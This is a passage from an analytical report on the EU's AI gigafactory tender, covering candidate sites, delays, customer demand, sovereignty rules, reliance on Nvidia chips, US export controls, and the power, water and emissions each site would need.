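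Portugal has promoted a site at Sines, a port south of Lisbon with a large data centre campus. Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for Phase 1 but had not reached an agreement by late October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). If the €200 million is a joint sum, it would match the EU's money for one large gigafactory but not two, so neither country could easily go ahead alone. Spain had secured another €50 million for Phase 2, but matching the EU's money in full for that phase could require €800 million.

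Sines also shows how low the opening minimum is. In October 2025 the British company Nscale agreed to install about 12,600 GB300 chips there for Microsoft, in a deal that didn't depend on the EU programme. By EuroHPC's index, those chips are equal to about 57,000 H100s, more than a large gigafactory needs to open.

Nscale is also part of AI Gigafactory Northern, a Nordic-Baltic bid that Stan reported in November. The other members are the Finnish network equipment maker Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia, the Finnish cloud provider Verda and the Estonian energy storage company Skeleton. Their range of expertise should help the bid's technical score, but they will still need governments to match the EU's money.

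The Czech plan has had problems at home and in Brussels. In *Sliby vs. realita*, Sedlák blamed bureaucracy for delaying it and noted that the Commission had moved the deadline again.

### The delays

The Commission had planned to open the official call in late 2025, but EuroHPC had no legal mandate for gigafactories until January 2026. The tender opened at the end of July, more than a year after the call for interest closed.

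EuroHPC then extended the deadline twice for each lot, because the national budgets were unfinished and because, according to El Derecho, bidders for the large sites needed more time to prepare.

The extension for medium sites in November also created extra work for bidders. EuroHPC JU told them it would disregard every draft and finished bid already in its submission system, for both lots, and that they would have to enter them again. There appears to be no public report of a completed bid for a large site by 3 December. Consortia had little reason to submit by then because the deadline had been extended, so the absence of reports is weak evidence about how many will compete.

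EuroHPC reportedly still aims to choose the winners in early 2027, though that is hardly realistic for the medium sites, whose bids are not due until February. Agence Europe expects construction to begin in 2027. A consortium that signs that spring would have 18 months to get ready, so it could open as late as autumn 2028. Nvidia plans to release the successor to Rubin in 2028, and a builder that gets the new chips early would need even fewer of them to reach the minimum.

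## Whether the customers, chips and power will be there

Public contracts will fill only a small part of a gigafactory. In its first phase, a large centre can receive €400 million from the EU and national governments over five years. At an illustrative price of €2.11 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would buy round-the-clock use of about 4,300 H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 40,000 a large centre must have when it opens. The operator has to sell the rest to other customers. It also needs chips, which come almost entirely from American companies, and a site with enough electricity.

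### Who would buy the computing time

Only a company that trains frontier models would want most of a gigafactory for itself, and the EU has one obvious candidate, Mistral. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a study for the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, counts 36 models that had taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train by October 2025. American developers had trained 28 of them, Chinese developers six and Mistral two.

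Sieker also mapped existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 chips in the US and Europe. AI developers either owned the largest clusters, as xAI does in Memphis, or rented them as anchor customers, as OpenAI does in Abilene. Sieker concluded that the EU was unlikely to find enough anchor customers and should plan for many smaller ones.

Mistral is already building elsewhere. It announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden in February 2026 and raised hundreds of millions of euros for a site near Paris in March, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s AI Boom Could Undermine Its Own Chip Strategy* puts the order for the Paris site at 13,800 Nvidia processors. If they are GB300s, they have the computing power of about 63,000 H100s, more than a large gigafactory needs to open.

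Mistral has not ruled out the EU programme. According to Creative Collaboration's *EU AI gigafactory plan stumbles as delays alienate partners* (2026), the company was discussing a €10 billion French project in June, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the programme's national approach "completely stupid" and wanted something larger and Europe-wide.

OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, is developing open models for the EU's languages. Its budget is about €37 million, more than half of it from the EU. At €2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the whole budget would rent a full-size large gigafactory for about eight days. The group could use some of the computing time that public buyers acquire, but it can't be a major commercial customer.

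The remaining potential customers are ordinary companies and public bodies. About 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat. Most companies adapt existing models or pay for finished services rather than train large models, so a gigafactory would need a great many of them as customers. Sieker found their demand difficult to assess, so the study gives good evidence that Europe lacks very large buyers but much weaker evidence that smaller ones couldn't use the capacity.

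Gigafactories would also compete for these smaller customers with neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds are often cheaper, and some of the leading ones, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European. Sieker therefore advised gigafactories to compete on support and ready-to-use software instead of price. EuroHPC's public contracts, which pay for development platforms and finished services, fit that advice.

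Some of the companies that might build a gigafactory have doubts too. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand, Creative Collaboration reported. This matters because Deutsche Telekom already sells computing services to German industry. The Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl, lost enthusiasm for the long tender process and is building its own data centre south of Berlin. By June 2026, interest had narrowed to about ten likely bidders.

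### Whether capacity creates demand

Supporters argue that demand will follow once the machines exist. A start-up can't plan a large training run on a computer that nobody has built, and a company that needs European legal protection may have no suitable provider today. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told critics that the plan was "not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute". Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that other countries will hesitate to cut off a continent that controls a large share of the world's computing power.

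Techzine also notes that demand for European data centres has exceeded supply for five years in a row. But American cloud companies rent much of the new space, so the shortage is weak evidence of demand for computing under European control.

Critics doubt that a lack of computing power is what holds European AI back. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, accepts that Europe needs more computing power but calls it "no magic pill". Kyosovska and Renda (2025) asked in another CEPS paper, *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, whether the centres would become "cathedrals in the desert". Sieker points to a shortage of AI specialists and to tighter limits on training data. An unused centre would be an expensive mistake because AI chips lose much of their value within about five years, even if nobody uses them.

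One researcher quoted by Science|Business advised the EU to "start small" and expand as the technology requires. EuroHPC has partly followed this approach by splitting each project into two phases. It also asks bidders for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent and signed contracts. The contracts will be the best evidence yet of whether the customers exist. Letters of intent should count for much less, since a company can usually sign one without committing any money.

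### The sovereignty rules

The Commission uses "sovereign compute" largely to mean legal protection. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data that it stores abroad. A hospital that rents machines from Microsoft in Frankfurt can't rule out such an order.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) are meant to keep gigafactories out of reach of such orders. Each consortium must appoint as coordinator an organisation established in the EU and under the effective control of EU member states, their organisations or their citizens. EuroHPC considers more than majority ownership, since a foreign investor can also gain control through veto rights, board seats or commercial ties. The coordinator must lead the project and can't be just an administrative intermediary.

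The centre must be in the EU, and its host company must be established there. Staff of the host or the coordinator must carry out critical work, such as system administration and disaster recovery, within the EU. The consortium can't subcontract core technical operations or data processing to entities in non-EU countries. Operational data, including logs and metadata, must stay in the EU under the law of a member state.

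A consortium without an EU-controlled coordinator is ineligible. EuroHPC awards points for meeting most of the other sovereignty rules, which gives evaluators more room for judgement.

EuroHPC also expects each centre to run on a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening. The stack is the set of programs that sit between the chips and the customer's model and assign jobs to machines, manage data and run finished models. Consortia should use open-source software where it performs well enough. The deadline is generous, because public payments for the first phase last five years and the European stack might be in use for only the last year.

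### The exception for cloud companies

The rules are looser for anchor customers, including hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). An anchor customer can keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity it rents, and the services it sells using that capacity may fall outside the sovereignty conditions.

Suppose Microsoft rented a third of a gigafactory and used it to sell AI services to a German carmaker. A European company would run the building and the machines. Microsoft would be responsible for handling the carmaker's data, and an American court could still order Microsoft to hand it over.

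Screening applies to the whole centre, including the end users of anchor customers. A Public Governance Body, which oversees each gigafactory, must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. This could keep a hostile company from using the chips, but it wouldn't protect the carmaker's data from American courts or make the carmaker less dependent on Microsoft.

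EuroHPC JU defends the exception by arguing that specialised cloud providers can help a centre open early and earn enough to survive, particularly in the first phase. Bidders must then explain how they will bring in more European customers over time.

In September 2026, Open Future, a think tank that works on digital public goods, argued that the buyers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce, which would defeat part of the programme's purpose. It also argued that building very large centres before the demand exists steers European AI towards the kind of development that needs them.

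The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had anticipated the problem in March. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it asked EuroHPC to reject consortia dominated by non-European hyperscalers and to reserve computing capacity for European users. The coordinator rule largely meets the first request. EuroHPC did not adopt the second, and the centres are open to users worldwide. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in priority access, but they are also the kind of customers the programme is meant to serve.

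The exception is hard to avoid if European demand is as weak as Sieker suggests, because some centres might never find lenders without large foreign customers. But a gigafactory with such customers could follow every rule and still spend its early years mainly supplying American cloud companies.

### EuroStack and the Cloud and AI Development Act

This dispute is part of a wider one over EuroStack, a proposal for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, from chips and networks to cloud services and AI. A 2025 report led by the Italian economist Francesca Bria put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. More than 90 companies and associations supported the idea in an open letter that March and asked governments to buy more European technology.

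The European Parliament's industry committee made a similar call in June 2025 for European infrastructure covering semiconductors, connectivity, cloud and AI, according to the Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*. The document also reports that the EU depends on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

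A gigafactory would meet only some of EuroStack's aims. It would have a European operator and, eventually, European software, but probably American chips and perhaps American cloud services. *The AI Gigafactory*, an article in Internet Policy Review, warns that even pooling the demand of European laboratories and start-ups could subsidise the companies the EU wants to depend on less. It discusses, as one alternative, a shared, open-source cloud that links the capacity of many European providers.

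The Cloud and AI Development Act could affect both the supply of computing and the demand for it. The Commission announced the Act in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits for efficient sites. It also planned a common policy on how public bodies buy cloud services. If that policy directs ministries and hospitals towards providers under European control, gigafactories could gain the steady customers they need. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ* presents the Act mainly as a response to Europe's shortage of computing power.

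The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the Act can take effect. Laws of this kind often take one to two years to negotiate. The Act is therefore unlikely to speed up the permits for the first centres, though it could still bring them customers.

### The dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia supplies most of the AI processors in Europe. Its hold on the market depends partly on software. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting that software. CEPS calls this an "Nvidia dependency trap", in which computers located in Europe depend on one American supplier.

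Nvidia has marketed its chips to European governments as a route to independence. In June 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted "sovereign AI" on a tour of European capitals, and the company announced projects with Mistral and Deutsche Telekom. Huang predicted that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. These projects give Europeans valuable control over where their data is kept and who runs the machines, but they increase Europe's dependence on Nvidia.

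In its August 2025 joint statement with the US on their trade deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Private companies buy most such chips, so the figure is closer to a forecast than a commitment. Letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm followed. All three are American, so buying from AMD or Qualcomm would reduce Europe's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US.

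Eighteen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how gigafactories would reduce such dependence, and Regnier declined to address their concerns directly, according to Techzine. France wants the centres to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly increasing demand for Nvidia's hardware, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*. european.cloud (2026) reports that consortia could reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups.

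EuroHPC gives up to 8 of the 100 technical points for a secure supply chain, including measures against dependence on a single supplier. It encourages but does not require bidders to introduce European chips by Phase 2, if they judge the chips good enough. The rest of its scoring rewards faster chips, which gives bidders good reason to choose Nvidia.

European chips can't yet replace Nvidia's for large training runs. France's SiPearl has designed a general-purpose processor for JUPITER, but JUPITER's AI computing runs on Nvidia chips. The Dutch company Axelera and the French company VSORA are developing chips for inference, which is an easier place to start than training. EuroHPC supports DARE, a €240 million project to develop European processors. A gigafactory could use some of these chips for inference in its second phase, but its main chips will almost certainly be American.

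Even a chip designed in Europe would need a factory to make it, and the most advanced factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC and its rivals need to print the most advanced chips.

### American export controls

The US government can also restrict the supply of chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 EU members. The basic limit was about 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, although approved companies could have imported more. It would have applied to ten of the 18 countries signed up to the gigafactory tender, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. A full-size gigafactory in Portugal would have needed twice the country's basic limit.

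The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Large European orders have continued since. Tech Policy Press reports that Deutsche Telekom's Munich centre is to have nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that Nscale plans to expand its Sines site for Microsoft to more than 66,000 processors from 2027. European companies can buy the chips for now, but a future American administration could restrict the supply again. EuroHPC scores bidders on how they plan to comply with export controls.

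### Electricity and the grid

A gigafactory must eventually have enough power for an IT load (mainly the electricity for computing equipment) of 120 megawatts at a medium site and 150 at a large one. EuroHPC's guide for the first phase is 15 to 30 megawatts for a medium centre and 20 to 50 for a large one.

The Phase 2 power figures look high for modern chips. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 130 kilowatts, so the roughly 29,000 GB200s needed for a large gigafactory would draw about 52 megawatts. Using all 150 megawatts for these racks would give the operator about 285,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the minimum. EuroHPC JU lets bidders propose a lower load if they can justify it. Many probably could, which would make it easier to find a site.

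A large grid connection can take far longer than the 18 months a consortium has to open its gigafactory. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin waited seven to ten years on average for a connection. Bidders that already have one are therefore the most likely to meet EuroHPC's timetable. Portugal's candidate site at Sines has power as well as undersea cables and a deep-water port, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

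The Nordic-Baltic consortium plans to split its centre among Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site it has not chosen yet, Stan reported. Spreading the chips out reduces the strain on each local grid, though one site must still reach full gigafactory size.

Clusters of this kind can add hundreds of megawatts of demand at a single point on the grid, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*. The study's author, Maria Nowicka, warns that without reform Europe could end up with costly stranded assets, Euronews (2026) reported. Here, that would mean centres that can't get enough electricity to earn back their cost.

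Electricity prices vary widely between the candidate countries. In 2024 the average wholesale price per megawatt-hour was about €46 in Finland, €63 in Spain, €79 in Germany and €108 in Italy. A constant load of 150 megawatts uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, which would have cost around €60 million in Finland and €142 million in Italy, excluding network charges, taxes and cooling. These prices predate the energy crisis that followed the 2026 war in Iran.

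The difference of about €80 million a year is large, but €5 billion of computing equipment that lasts five years costs €1 billion a year. An early grid connection may well be worth more to a builder than cheap electricity.

According to Science|Business, CEPS and interface favour northern countries such as Sweden and Finland, where power is cheap and clean, and cold air reduces the need for cooling. CEPS fears that the EU will spread the sites across member states as a political compromise. EuroHPC ranks bids on their merits, but it can choose only among countries whose governments have committed money.

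### Water and the environment

Data centres cooled by evaporating water use roughly 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 150-megawatt gigafactory would use about 2.4 million cubic metres a year, as much as the households in a town of 50,000 people. This would be a serious problem in a dry region. The Spanish consortium's proposed site is at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, which had a severe drought from 2021 to 2024. A closed cooling system needs far less water but can use more electricity in hot weather. The existing data centre campus at Sines uses seawater.

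The climate impact also depends heavily on the site. With the average power mix of 2024, a medium gigafactory running at 120 megawatts would cause more than 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year in Poland, which still burns a lot of coal, and about 40,000 in France, which relies on nuclear power. Both countries are candidates for a medium site. In *European AI gigafactories*, Kyosovska raises concerns about the centres' use of resources and effects on nearby communities, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' electricity demand worldwide will rise by 165% between 2023 and 2030.

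EuroHPC gives sustainability and energy efficiency 10 of the 100 technical points. Evaluators consider the use of renewable or low-carbon energy and plans to limit water use and emissions. Builders must score at least 5, but improving a plan from mediocre to excellent adds at most 2 percentage points to the overall quality score.
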